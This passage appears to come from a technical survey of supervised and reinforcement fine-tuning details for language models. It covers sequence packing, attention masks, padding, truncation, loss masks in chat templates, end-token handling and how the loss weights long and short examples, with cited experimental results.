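When Krell and colleagues removed the block-diagonal mask from BERT training on packed sequences, training loss and accuracy became much worse, and longer training did not help. When they kept the mask but did not restart the position numbers for each example, accuracy stalled at 71.8%, just short of the 72.1% target. BERT reads in both directions, so without the mask every example in a pack can disturb every other, whereas in a model that predicts the next token, an example can disturb only those after it.

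Kundu and colleagues' results suggest a smaller effect for such models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 20,000 short instruction examples, with 64 padded rows per update:

| Method | Updates (approximate) | Training time (seconds) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 312 | 1,526 | 1.266 |
| Full packs, attention crosses boundaries | 37 | 388 | 1.579 |
| Full packs, attention separated | 37 | 366 | 1.578 |
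| Only the examples of each micro-batch joined, attention separated | 312 | 809 | 1.262 |

Separating the examples in full packs reduced the loss by only 0.001. Kundu and colleagues attribute the gap between full packs and padding to the number of updates. Packing made fewer updates because each pack held 8.5 examples on average and the batch size was still measured in rows. Separating the examples lowered the loss in eight of the ten models in this test and raised it in two, usually by less than 0.1. Validation losses from packed and padded runs are not always comparable. In Li and colleagues' UltraChat experiments, packing had a higher validation loss than padding (1.18 against 0.85), but the two averages used different denominators, and the packed model did as well as the others on MMLU, a knowledge test.

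Packing puts more examples in each update. To keep the number the same, Krell and colleagues recommend dividing the batch size by the average number of examples per pack, which in their case meant halving the number of accumulation steps. Without this adjustment, there are fewer updates, and a small dataset may leave too few. This may also be why *Packing Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends packing for large models or datasets.

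*Mixture-of-Instructions* (2024) reports that letting examples packed into the same sequence attend to each other hurt complex reasoning but improved coding and mathematics, perhaps because a similar neighboring example acts like a worked example in a prompt. A mask that separated chunks of the packed sequence kept those gains and also improved reasoning.

### Ten short examples and one long one

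Even with perfect masks, packing can distort the weight of each example. Suppose one pack holds ten short conversations and another holds a single conversation about a long report. Each of the eleven answers has 300 loss tokens. If the program averages the loss within each pack and then across packs, the weights are:

| Objective | Each short conversation | The long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average per pack | 5% | 50% |
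| Token mean | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Sequence mean | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The long conversation counts ten times as much as a short one because its prompt, which isn't in the loss, fills a whole row. This is the mean-of-means error, caused here by averaging within each pack and then across packs. Dividing the summed loss by the global token count restores the token mean. Restoring the sequence mean takes more work, because a packed row can hold several examples, so code that averages over each row no longer averages over each example.

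Krell and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that, on tasks that average the loss per sequence, a pack of one sequence would count as much as a pack of three. Their fix, which they called unpacking, uses the sequence boundaries to compute a separate loss for each sequence before adding the losses up.

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, reached the same result by rescaling. For M examples in K packs, they multiply the summed loss of example i by

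K / (N_i × M)

where N_i is its number of loss tokens. They add up the results within each pack and average over the packs. The averaging divides by K, which leaves each example's mean loss divided by M. In the case above, the factor is 2/(300 × 11) for all eleven examples. M and K have to cover the whole update, or the weights again depend on how the program splits the batch.

The benefit was smaller than the paper's headline figure of 10%. On LongBench-Chat, GPT-4 grades answers to 50 questions about long texts from 1 to 10. The correction raised ChatGLM3-6B's score from 5.76 to 6.21 (8%) and Llama-2-7B's from 5.89 to 6.10 (4%). Both models lost about a point out of 100 on questions about single documents. The correction does make the code compute the stated objective, but results from so few questions are weak evidence that it improves the model.

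Averaging the loss by sequence can also be the wrong choice. LongAlign's data had long inputs, but several of the same researchers later trained models to write very long outputs. *LongWriter* (2024) reports that averaging by sequence made those models worse, because each token of a long answer counted for too little, so it averaged by token instead. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses both methods on packed data, with a token mean over the global batch in the first SFT stage and equal weight per conversation in the second.

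Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Balance Packing*, compared four normalizers for Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of short and very long examples:

| Normalizer | General tasks | Ruler at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 56.7 | 65.2 |
| Sequence mean | 55.5 | 46.1 |
| Token mean of each local batch | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Average token count of the global batch | 58.2 | 70.8 |

The sequence mean did far worse than the other methods on Ruler, which tests how well a model uses a long context. The last method divides each device's summed loss by its number of batch entries times the average token count per entry in the global batch. If every device has the same number of entries, averaging over the devices gives exactly the global token mean. The last two rows therefore compare a mean of means with a corrected version, which appears to add 1.6 points on general tasks. However,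 Yao and colleagues report the same rise from 56.6 to 58.2 for a curriculum that starts with short examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the normalizer.

### Padding in the wrong places

Pretraining code can number positions from 0 to T − 1 and omit the padding mask because every row is full. This still mostly works for a next-token model when sequences are padded on the right. The real tokens come before the padding and cannot attend to it, so the program only has to exclude the padding from the loss.

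Mistakes in handling padding matter more when it is on the left. Generation programs pad on the left because they add new tokens at the right end of each row, and reinforcement learning code often inherits the format. If a five-token row holds two padding tokens followed by "the cat sat", a program without a mask lets all three words attend to the padding and gives them positions 2 to 4 instead of 0 to 2. With rotary embeddings the shift is harmless once the mask is right, but with learned position embeddings it changes the model's predictions. The amount of padding depends on the longest example in the batch, so the same text can get different probabilities in different batches. The usual fix is to compute each token's position from the mask by counting the real tokens up to and including it, then subtracting one.

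Every other average over the batch needs the mask too. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and add a loss that penalizes uneven use of them. If a batch is half padding and this loss isn't masked, half of the tokens used to measure expert use are padding. Padding tokens are identical, so many of them may go to the same experts, and the penalty would then needlessly steer real tokens away from those experts.

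Most documented cases of damage from padding involve diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions across a whole row instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA, one such model, used end tokens as padding and trained on them like any other token. If a row of 1,024 tokens holds a 24-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the remaining 900 are end tokens, which make up 90% of the tokens the model learns to predict. *BackPlay* (2026) reports that models trained this way stop too early, and fixes this by training on only the first 16 end tokens after each answer, which reduces their share to 14% in this example.

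*Dream-Coder 7B* (2025), which describes another diffusion model, also traced unstable generation to excessive loss from padding. It cut each response to the length of a randomly chosen example in the batch and, during generation, applied a gradually fading penalty to padding tokens.

### Answers without an ending

Most programs cut an overlong example on the right, which removes the end of the answer and the end token that marks where to stop. The model still trains on thousands of positions where the correct next token is not an end token, but never on the one where it is. Masking the end token out of the loss has much the same effect. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this effect on purpose. Its training examples have an end token after a critique that confirms the first answer, but none after a critique that finds an error, so the model learns to go on and write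 a revision.

OPT-IML truncated overlong examples from the left, which keeps the ending but may remove the instructions. K2-V2 skipped overlong examples, which keeps the remaining ones intact but probably removes the hardest problems from reasoning data, since these tend to have the longest solutions.

The choice matters most when many examples are near the limit. In Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, 20% of the programming solutions were longer than 20,000 tokens. The developers saved enough memory to raise the limit for their 32-billion-parameter model to 22,528 tokens, but still had to cut 9% of the data.

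Packing can also cut examples that would fit in a row on their own. If the program splits the joined text at fixed intervals, as in pretraining, a question may end up in one row and its answer in the next. When Hugging Face packed its reasoning data into fixed chunks, the model could barely solve any problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Without packing, the model improved for several epochs. Hugging Face suspects that training only on C++ solutions and testing in Python exaggerated the difference, but packing did worse on every dataset it tried.

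*OpenThoughts* (2025) attributes the problem to splitting examples rather than to packing them. Its developers used software that packs only whole, short examples, and the packed model scored higher than the unpacked one on four of seven benchmarks, lower on two and the same on one. They did not rerun Hugging Face's experiment with whole examples, but their explanation fits both results. K2-V2's developers also packed examples together only if they all fit in full, and truncated none.

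In reinforcement learning, a response that reaches the length cap usually has no final answer, so the grader marks it wrong. In the earlier example of 16 responses with 4 correct ones, suppose the cap cuts off a correct one just before its answer. Its advantage changes from +1.73 to −0.48, and the update makes all of its reasoning less likely. Developers who want answers within a length limit intend this penalty, but if they set the cap only to save memory, they are training the model to avoid sound reasoning because it was long.

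Some recipes exclude truncated responses from the loss, or use a penalty that grows as a response approaches the length limit. The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects that harder problems need longer reasoning, so excluding long responses makes the model worse at hard problems. The argument is plausible, but kalomaze concedes that too many other factors varied to prove it. Other developers had attributed the same decline in test scores to small batches.

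The share of truncated responses can also rise during training. *SimpleOPD* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, where a model generates responses and learns from a teacher model's predictions on them. As training continued, the responses became much longer and more repetitive, and more of them reached the length limit. One of the two models still improved modestly on its tasks, so someone watching only its scores would have missed the problem.

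Developers can separately train a model to end its reasoning. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes taking the model's own reasoning, inserting the closing tag at 30,000 tokens, and training on that tag alone. This made a 14-billion-parameter model less likely to run past its context limit, but somewhat less accurate. The report does not attribute the long responses to truncated training data.

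### Batches of similar length

A program can also reduce padding by batching examples of similar length together. If every batch has the same number of examples, the number of tokens varies widely between batches. A token budget for each batch avoids this by varying the number of examples instead.

Li and colleagues' system uses a budget. Each rank collects 1,024 examples, measures their lengths after all preprocessing and sorts them. With a budget of 12,288 tokens, it then puts about 12 examples of 1,000 tokens in a batch, or 122 examples of 100 tokens. The ranks also have to agree on the number of batches, since all of them must take part in every exchange of gradients. Here are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, with examples per second followed by validation loss:

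| Dataset | Random, fixed number | Sorted, fixed number | Token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 5.8; 0.849 | 8.1; 0.884 | 10.2; 0.856 |
| LLaVA | 14.4; 1.055 | 20.5; 1.178 | 24.9; 1.094 |
| ShareGPT4o | 2.4; 1.191 | 2.4; 1.218 | 5.8; 1.227 |

Batching by token budget was 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast as random batching but had a slightly higher loss on all three datasets. One likely reason is that it made fewer updates. Both methods ran for one epoch at the same learning rate, but on ShareGPT4o each token-budget update covered 52.8 examples on average, compared with 8 for random batches. Li and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal numbers of updates, so the effect of grouping alone is unknown.

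Packing changes the size of an update even more. When Yao and colleagues set the limit to 128,000 tokens, each GPU had room for only one unpacked example, and examples averaged about 900 tokens. Packing filled all 128,000 tokens and cut training from 38.0 GPU-days to 5.2, while sorting cut it only to 33.3. But each packed update covered about 140 times as many tokens as an unpacked one.

In reinforcement learning, the program has to form new packs at every step because the model generates new responses each time. LMSYS's Miles framework estimates how many packs each rank needs and uses the highest number on all ranks. It then distributes the responses so that the packs have nearly equal token totals, and separates the responses again to compute the loss. These packs mix long and short responses, whereas sorting by length groups similar ones together.

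Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, isolated what sorting does to the loss. They trained an 87-million-parameter model on recorded speech converted to tokens, with 64 pieces per batch and eight random seeds. Grouping pieces of similar length increased the relative spread of tokens per batch from 4% to 31%. They grouped only in the first epoch and measured perplexity, a transformation of the average loss for which lower is better:

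| Loss | Random batches | Grouped in the first epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Average over each batch's tokens | 31.857 | 31.682 |
| Sum divided by a constant | 31.856 | 31.880 |

Grouping pieces by length appeared to help, but only when the program averaged over each batch. That average gave tokens in the shortest quarter of the pieces 2.9 times the weight of those in the longest quarter. With a constant normalizer, every token had the same weight and the benefit disappeared. Dividing by the global token count would not have removed the imbalance, because it equalizes token weights only within an update, and grouping put short and long pieces in different updates.

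Grouping in every epoch raised perplexity by 1.2. When Song and colleagues kept the batches fixed but ordered them from long to short in every epoch, perplexity rose by 2.9. The model was small and the data were speech, so these figures may not apply to large text models.

Bai and colleagues had also expected sorted batches to cause trouble, but found no consistent harm. On LongBench-Chat, sorting lowered ChatGLM3-6B's score from 5.87 to 5.40 and raised Llama-2-7B's from 5.95 to 6.38. They suggest gradient accumulation helped. Each update combined 12 batches from different parts of the sorted data, so it still contained both short and long examples. Li and colleagues used no accumulation, which may be why sorting raised their validation loss on all three datasets.

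## Loss masks, special tokens and chat templates

In pretraining, the model should learn to predict every token, so the text itself can serve as the targets. In a conversation, the model usually needs to learn only the assistant's role. Fine-tuning code therefore uses a chat template to turn a list of messages into one text, with special tokens that mark each turn's start, end and role. A loss mask then selects the tokens the model should learn to write.

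### A ten-token example

Suppose a user writes "Name a color" and the assistant answers "Dark blue". With one token per word, four markers and one padding token, the row looks like this:

| Position | Token | Label | Next token, predicted here | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | begin marker | −100 | user marker | no |
| 1 | user marker | −100 | Name | no |
| 2 | Name | −100 | a | no |
| 3 | a | −100 | color | no |
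| 4 | color | −100 | assistant marker | no |
| 5 | assistant marker | −100 | Dark | yes |
| 6 | Dark | Dark | blue | yes |
| 7 | blue | blue | end marker | yes |
| 8 | end marker | end marker | padding | no |
| 9 | padding | −100 | nothing | no |

The program compares the prediction at each position with the label one position later. The prediction at position 5 therefore contributes to the loss even though that position's own label is −100, while position 8 has a label but its prediction is not used. The row's three loss tokens are the two words of the answer and the end marker.

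This shift is easy to get wrong. If a program computes the loss at every position and multiplies it by a mask for positions 6 to 8, it trains the model on "blue", the end marker and the padding, but never on the first word of the answer. If a developer shifts the labels and the library shifts them again, the model learns to write "blue" straight after the assistant marker. The first mistake is harder to notice because it affects only one word per answer, while the second soon produces broken text.

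In a longer conversation, developers usually train on every assistant turn, including its end marker and any calls to tools such as a search engine.

### Finding the answer

A collator is the code that assembles examples into a batch. According to an answer in the forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, the standard language-modeling collator in Transformers copies the tokens into the labels and masks only the padding. If a developer gives it a conversation without further preparation, the model also learns to write the user's questions.

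TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, used to offer a collator that searched each row for a fixed string so that the model trained only on what followed. The example in the *TRL documentation* searches for "### Answer:" with a space in front. The search compares token IDs, and a tokenizer may split the same string differently depending on what comes before it. If the tokenizer merges the space with the preceding line break, the search fails, and the model trains on the whole row or on none of it, depending on how the code handles the failure. TRL has since replaced this collator, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still includes code that uses it.

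Another method is to tokenize the prompt alone, count its tokens and mask that many at the start of the full row. Suppose the prompt is "Color: ", ending in a space, and the answer is "blue". Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. The prompt alone then has three tokens ("Color", ":" and " "), but the full text also has three ("Color", ":" and " blue"), so masking three tokens removes the entire answer from the loss. The examples in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, TRL's current manual, avoid this problem by putting the space in the answer.

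Counting also fails if a new message changes the earlier text. Some templates for reasoning models remove the reasoning from earlier turns, which moves all the later boundaries. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes corrected templates that leave earlier text unchanged for several model families, including Gemma and DeepSeek-V3. These templates also put markers around the assistant's text, so the tokenizer can produce the mask directly.

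If the template has no such markers, this method cannot build a usable mask. Verma's (2026) book on failed training runs, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports this problem with Qwen3.5's template. When users turn on TRL's `assistant_only_loss` setting, some versions stop with an error, while others produce a mask of zeros and continue. Verma writes that the loss can look plausible even though the model learns nothing. However, if every mask is zero, the loss is either zero or undefined, so a loss that falls normally points to the opposite mistake, in which the program ignores the mask and trains on everything. Verma gives no test scores for either case. The fix is to add the markers and check that each example has at least one loss token.

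TRL now adds the markers itself for known model families such as Qwen3. In the 2026 forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a user had added them to Qwen3.5's template by hand, but TRL still blocked training because the model can also process images. TRL does not support `assistant_only_loss` for such models, even when the training data contain only text. One reply attributes the problem to a gap between the uses that TRL supports rather than a simple mistake by the user, and describes the implementation behind the setting as still fragile.

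The dataset's format also affects which tokens are included in the loss. By default, TRL trains only on the completion if examples have separate prompt and completion fields, and on the whole conversation if they contain a list of messages. Converting a dataset from one format to the other therefore changes the objective, even if all the settings stay the same. According to a reply in the forum thread *MedGemma finetuning*, this is why Google's tutorial notebook for its medical model MedGemma trains on both prompts and answers.

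### Models that do not stop

In the example, the end token at position 8 is the only loss token that teaches the model to stop. Developers often reuse the end token as padding, and the collator then masks every token with that ID, including the real end token. Only two loss tokens remain. As with truncated answers, the model never learns when to stop and keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

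In the conference talk *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, Daniel Han (2024) names Phi-3 as a model whose padding and end tokens are the same. If the end tokens are masked along with the padding, the problem doesn't show up in the training logs, because TRL calculates the loss and token accuracy only over unmasked tokens.

The simplest fix is to use a separate padding token. Unsloth chooses an unused token from the vocabulary or adds a new one. In the forum thread *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?*, a user proposes a collator that trains on the first end token in each row and masks the rest. This works for single answers, but if the template ends every turn with the same token, the collator would train the model to stop only after the first turn. Leaving all the padding in the loss can make models stop too early, as happened with LLaDA.

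A model may also fail to stop because the training data contain no end tokens. The GitHub user vwxyzjn, in *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, traced the problem to TRL's preprocessing, which did not always add an end token to plain-text examples. The problem can also occur when the template ends turns with one token but the generation program stops only at another. In its manual, Hugging Face tells users of Qwen2.5-1.5B to set the end token to match the template.

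Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, measured how much masking the loss on the end token can lower a test score. They continued the pretraining of a model at Baidu with this error in the training code. Most of the model's test scores improved, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. When they restored the loss on the end token and trained on the same data, the score rose to 66.44, about 19 points above the original model's. The additional training had helped, but the masking error made it look as if the model had become worse at reasoning. This was continued pretraining, so the drop in SFT could be larger or smaller.

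Reinforcement learning code can have the opposite bug and count padding as part of the response. Verma describes a case in verl, where the mask includes everything up to the first end token. If a response has no end token, the mask also includes the padding up to the length cap. For a 1,000-token response in a row of 4,000, three quarters of the counted tokens would be padding. This also distorts advantage normalization, and Verma considers the bug especially dangerous for programming tasks, where many attempts never produce an end token. Verma's fix also excludes every token that matches the padding token, which would again remove the real end token if the same token is used for both.

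### Doubled and untrained markers

Many chat templates include a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and many tokenizers add one automatically. If both happen, each training row starts with two. The model isn't trained to predict the BOS token, so the loss looks normal. But if the inference code adds only one, the model sees a different format from the one it trained on. Han says this lowers accuracy but gives no figures, and names Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma as affected. Developers can check for the duplicate by printing the first few tokens of a training row, and fix it by turning off one of the two sources.

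Special tokens can also be untrained. Llama 3's base model was pretrained without the markers for turn headers and turn endings, and some of their embeddings (the vectors that represent them in the network) are zero. Han warns that using the chat version's template with the base model can make the gradients NaN ("not a number", from an undefined calculation). One fix is to set these embeddings to the average of the trained ones, leaving the untrained tokens out of both the sum and the count. Including them in the count would make the average too small. Another fix is to train the embeddings and the output layer.

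Some developers mask special tokens on purpose. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes masking user instructions and control tokens so that the model focuses on the content. This makes sense for role markers, which the template inserts, but the model has to write the end marker and any tool-call markers itself.

*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) tested masks on tool calls in on-policy distillation. When the researchers masked only the opening and closing markers, 4,424 of 15,441 calls on the τ² test (29%) contained invalid JSON. When they masked the whole call, only 33 of 11,905 did (0.3%). Training on the contents without the markers apparently damaged the model's ability to write valid JSON, which it kept when it received no training on calls. When the researchers masked every token that received negative feedback, 88% of the correctly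 formatted calls named tools that did not exist.

The template also has to stay the same after training. Verma describes runs where the reward rose in training but test results fell, and formatting errors appeared only in the tests. This happened because the training and test programs used different templates.

### Output from tools

When a model uses tools, the conversation contains search results, web pages and terminal output that the model did not write. Verma's rule is to train on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and mask all tool output. A model trained on tool output may learn to invent results instead of waiting for real ones. Typical symptoms are test scores that fall during training and a model that starts reciting text from its context.

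In reinforcement learning, masking tool output is clearly right. The update makes every unmasked token in a failed attempt less likely, including accurate search results over whose wording the model had no control. In SFT, the case is weaker. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which about 45% of the tokens were terminal output. One version of each model trained only on the commands and reasoning, and another also trained on the output. They then trained all of them with standard GRPO, without any loss for predicting terminal output, and tested them on 89 terminal tasks:

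| Model and measure | Trained on actions only | Trained on actions and output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, best of 16 | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, best of 16 | 23.6% | 27.0% |

After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model did better on both measures if it had also been trained on terminal output. The larger model became less reliable on a single attempt but solved more tasks over repeated attempts. Before GRPO, training on the output had made little difference to the smaller model's scores and had slightly lowered the larger model's. Zhang and colleagues also found that training only on actions made the models worse at predicting terminal output than they had been before fine-tuning. They suggest that predicting the consequences of commands leaves GRPO more alternatives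 to explore.

The reported uncertainties, 0.4 to 1.4 points, cover only repeated attempts with the same trained models, so new training runs could change the differences. The results don't contradict Verma's warning about invented tool output, because the testing software always inserted the real output and the models never had to write any. But they show that masking tool output in SFT is not always the better choice.

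### Micro-batches with no loss tokens

A micro-batch can end up with no loss tokens because of truncation or a mask that misses every answer. The average loss is then 0/0, which evaluates to NaN. If the code multiplies the losses by the mask and divides by the sum of the mask, the gradient becomes NaN as well. Adding anything to NaN gives NaN, so gradient accumulation and averaging spread it to every rank, and the next update can turn all the weights into NaN. Some library functions skip masked positions in the backward pass and return a gradient of zero. With these, only the logged loss is NaN.

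Many programs prevent the division by zero by using a denominator of at least 1, but this can hide the missing answers. In a mean of means over four micro-batches, an empty one adds nothing to the sum but is still counted in the denominator, so the gradient is three quarters of what it would be without the empty micro-batch. Dividing by the global token count avoids this, unless the entire batch is empty. It still helps to remove such examples beforehand and record how many there were, since a large number indicates a faulty mask. Verma's team once attributed a NaN to numerical precision before finding a data and masking bug.

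A mask can also remove most of a batch without emptying it. Verma followed a common recommendation to exclude truncated responses from a reinforcement learning run, but a large share of the useful responses reached the length cap. Too few responses remained in each group to compare, and the reward stopped improving. Verma solved this by raising the cap.

### Training on the prompt

Developers usually mask the prompt out of the loss because the model doesn't need to write it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also warns that a model trained on prompts may memorize them. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), a report on an Arabic and English model, says masking also keeps short responses from being penalized. For example, with a 900-token prompt and a 10-token answer, the answer would get about 1% of the weight if every token counted toward the loss.

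A compromise is to include the prompt in the loss at a lower weight. With 900 prompt tokens and 100 answer tokens, the answer gets 10% of the example's weight if all tokens count equally, and 53% if each prompt token counts a tenth as much. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared such weights on five models and three training datasets. The best results came from a low to moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate to high weight on the answer. Models trained this way were also better starting points for preference optimization.

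*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 synthetic examples with and without the prompt in the loss. Including the prompt raised the average score from 38.7 to 39.4, and the average excluding English and French from 29.7 to 31.8. These are small differences from one pair of runs. Prompts may be more useful in languages the model has seen little of, since they give it more text to learn from.

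Developers who train on the prompt can still leave the template's markers out of the loss, as *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) does, because the markers are the same in every example. If prompt tokens have a lower weight, the denominator should be the sum of the weights. With 900 prompt tokens at a weight of 0.1 and 100 answer tokens at a weight of 1, that sum is 190. Dividing by the 100 answer tokens instead would make the loss larger for batches with longer prompts.

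## Weighting long and short examples in supervised fine-tuning

Developers still have to decide how much a long response should count compared with a short one, even if their program masks the right tokens, keeps packed examples apart and divides by the right count. Pretraining avoids this decision because all rows have the same length. In SFT, every way of averaging the loss sets this weighting, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

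### One formula for all the averages

Suppose an update covers M responses, and response i has n_i loss tokens with an average loss of a_i. If w(n) is the weight of a response with n loss tokens, the loss is

(w(n₁)a₁ + … + w(n_M)a_M) / (w(n₁) + … + w(n_M))

With w(n) = n, each term in the numerator is the summed loss of one response and the denominator is the total number of loss tokens, so the formula gives the token mean. With w(n) = 1, it gives the sequence mean. A compromise is w(n) = √n, which gives a response with 16 times as many tokens 4 times the weight. In each case the tokens of a response share its weight equally, so each token gets w(n)/n. Here are the shares for an update with one response of 30 tokens and one of 1,000:

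| Weighting | w(n) | Weight per token | 30-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | n | 1 | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Square root | √n | 1/√n | 14.8% | 85.2% |
| Sequence mean | 1 | 1/n | 50% | 50% |

A token in the short response counts 5.8 times as much as one in the long response under square-root weighting, and 33 times as much under the sequence mean. These weights do not depend on how the program splits the update into micro-batches, unlike the accidental weights that come from averaging each micro-batch separately.

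### The case for each weighting

The token mean has the simplest statistical justification. A model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the negative log-probability of a dataset is the sum of −log p over all its tokens. Minimizing this sum is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model. The token mean divides the sum by the number of tokens in the dataset, which is fixed, so the same parameters minimize both. A flexible enough model trained this way reproduces the frequencies in the data, so if half of the answers to a prompt are short, it gives short answers half of the time.

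The sequence mean does not have this property. Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers, one of 10 tokens and one of 90, which start with the same words. Where they diverge, the token that leads to the short answer has a weight of 1/10, and the token that leads to the long one has a weight of 1/90. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to these weights, so the model chooses the short answer 90% of the time. With square-root weighting, it chooses the short answer 75% of the time, and with the token mean, 50%.

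*Length Value Model* (2026), a paper on predicting response length token by token, derives the same kind of shift for its own loss. A weight of 1/length depends on how the response will continue, so it favors shorter continuations. But a weight that depends only on the text so far leaves the best prediction unchanged. The derivation is for a model that predicts a number, but the same reasoning applies to next-token prediction. This suggests that weighting examples by task or prompt, instead of by answer length, can make short tasks count for more without pushing the model toward brevity.

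The argument for the sequence mean is that people usually build SFT datasets one example at a time. If they include a correct one-word classification and a long essay, they may want the model to learn equally from both. Under the token mean, the classification counts less than one sentence of the essay. Many of the essay's tokens are also easy to predict from the ones before, so the model rarely learns a hundred times as much from 1,000 tokens as from 10.

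Weighting each example by the square root of its length limits both problems without removing either. Bie, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this weighting in *LLaDA2.0-Uni* to fine-tune a diffusion language model that handles text and images, because their examples differ in length by up to two orders of magnitude. They argue that long examples would dominate the gradient under the token mean, while the sequence mean would encourage short answers. Both points are correct, but any weight w(n) = n^α with α between 0 and 1 is also a compromise between the two means, so the choice of α = ½ has to rest on experiments.

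### What developers have measured

*OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) directly compares the token mean with the sequence mean. OvisOCR3 is a model with 0.8 billion parameters that reads documents. One of its training stages used about 8.8 million examples from five kinds of task, each making up 16% to 23% of the total. General text recognition, which includes reading signs and handwriting, made up 22.8% of the examples but only 5.2% of the loss tokens, because its answers were short. For key information extraction, such as reading the date and total from a receipt, the figures were 16.1% and 2.5%. Responses in the other three tasks were on average about seven times as long as those in text recognition and ten times as long as those in information extraction.

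The developers trained two versions of the model from the same starting point, one with each average. As expected, the sequence mean did better on tasks with short responses, including the two just described, since it raised the weight of text recognition 4.4-fold and information extraction 6.4-fold. The developers then merged the parameters of both versions into a single model for the next stage.

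The best measurements of the square root come from pretraining. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model for text and images whose last pretraining stage uses rows of up to 256,000 tokens. Each row packs together samples of very different lengths, some with masked prompts, so the data resemble an SFT mixture more than a plain stream of text. The developers used the token mean for shorter rows, then compared it with the square root at full length, training each version on 100 billion tokens:

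| Benchmarks | Change from token mean to square root |
|---|---|
| Text, average | 0.00 |
| Text: knowledge | +0.20 |
| Text: mathematics and reasoning | −0.07 |
| Text: code | −0.29 |
| Images and text, average | +0.73 |
| Images and text: locating objects | +3.93 |
| Long contexts, average | +0.46 |

Almost all of the improvement on images came from locating objects, while every other image category changed by at most 0.25 points. One likely reason is that the answers to these questions are often just a few coordinates, which have little weight under the token mean. However, the experiment did not show which sample lengths were responsible. Long-context scores also rose slightly, even though the longest samples had lost weight. The developers kept the square root, but the result is for one model in pretraining, and the benefit in SFT may differ.

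In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) weighted all tokens equally. After finding the averaging error described earlier, they fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on the previous Tülu version's data with several loss types and learning rates. A summed loss with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. They also report that weighting tokens equally generally gave better results on their early data mixtures, and they cite earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues as evidence that reweighting examples can have large effects.

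Comparisons like these need several runs, because the random seed alone can change the scores noticeably. Three 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models that differed only in their SFT seed had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Five 8-billion-parameter models varied less, from 59.8 to 60.1. With only one run per weighting, the worse weighting could easily score higher on a large model.

Which weighting looks better also depends on which tasks developers test. In the experiments described under packing, LongAlign's correction toward equal weight per example improved answers about long texts, while LongWriter needed the token mean to produce long answers. So a developer who tests mostly on short questions will tend to prefer the sequence mean, even if the model has become worse at writing essays.

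### Percentages of examples and percentages of tokens

Developers usually state pretraining mixtures in tokens. If 10% of the mixture is code, code makes up about 10% of the loss. SFT mixtures are often stated in examples, and a share of the examples is a share of the loss only under the sequence mean. In general, if group A makes up a fraction p_A of the examples, and W_A is the average of w(n) over its responses, its share of the loss is

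p_A W_A / (p_A W_A + p_B W_B + …)

Suppose 10% of the examples have answers of 100 loss tokens and the rest have answers of 1,000. The short answers make up 10% of the loss under the sequence mean, 3.4% under square-root weighting and 1.1% under the token mean. They would have to be 53% of the examples to make up 10% of the loss under the token mean. The same calculation gives the share of the loss that comes from refusals in a safety mixture.

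Some reports measure data in both examples and tokens. Bie and colleagues describe their dataset for fine-tuning image understanding as about 60 million examples, with one text-only example for every five that include images, but give the length of the SFT stage as 80 billion tokens. Readers can't tell from this ratio how much of the loss comes from text-only examples. In *Youtu-VL 2.0*, image-and-text data make up 10% to 15% of the training tokens in the early stages, but the data loader enforces the mixture by giving each rank a fixed number of image-and-text samples per update. w(n) then determines how much each sample in the update counts.

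Developers can also change how often short examples appear in the mixture. Including every short example ten times has the same average effect on the gradient as multiplying its weight by ten, though it takes more computation. This makes mixture percentages hard to transfer between projects. A team that tuned its percentages with the token mean may have added extra short examples to make up for their low weight. If so, another team that uses the same mixture with the sequence mean would give those examples too much weight.

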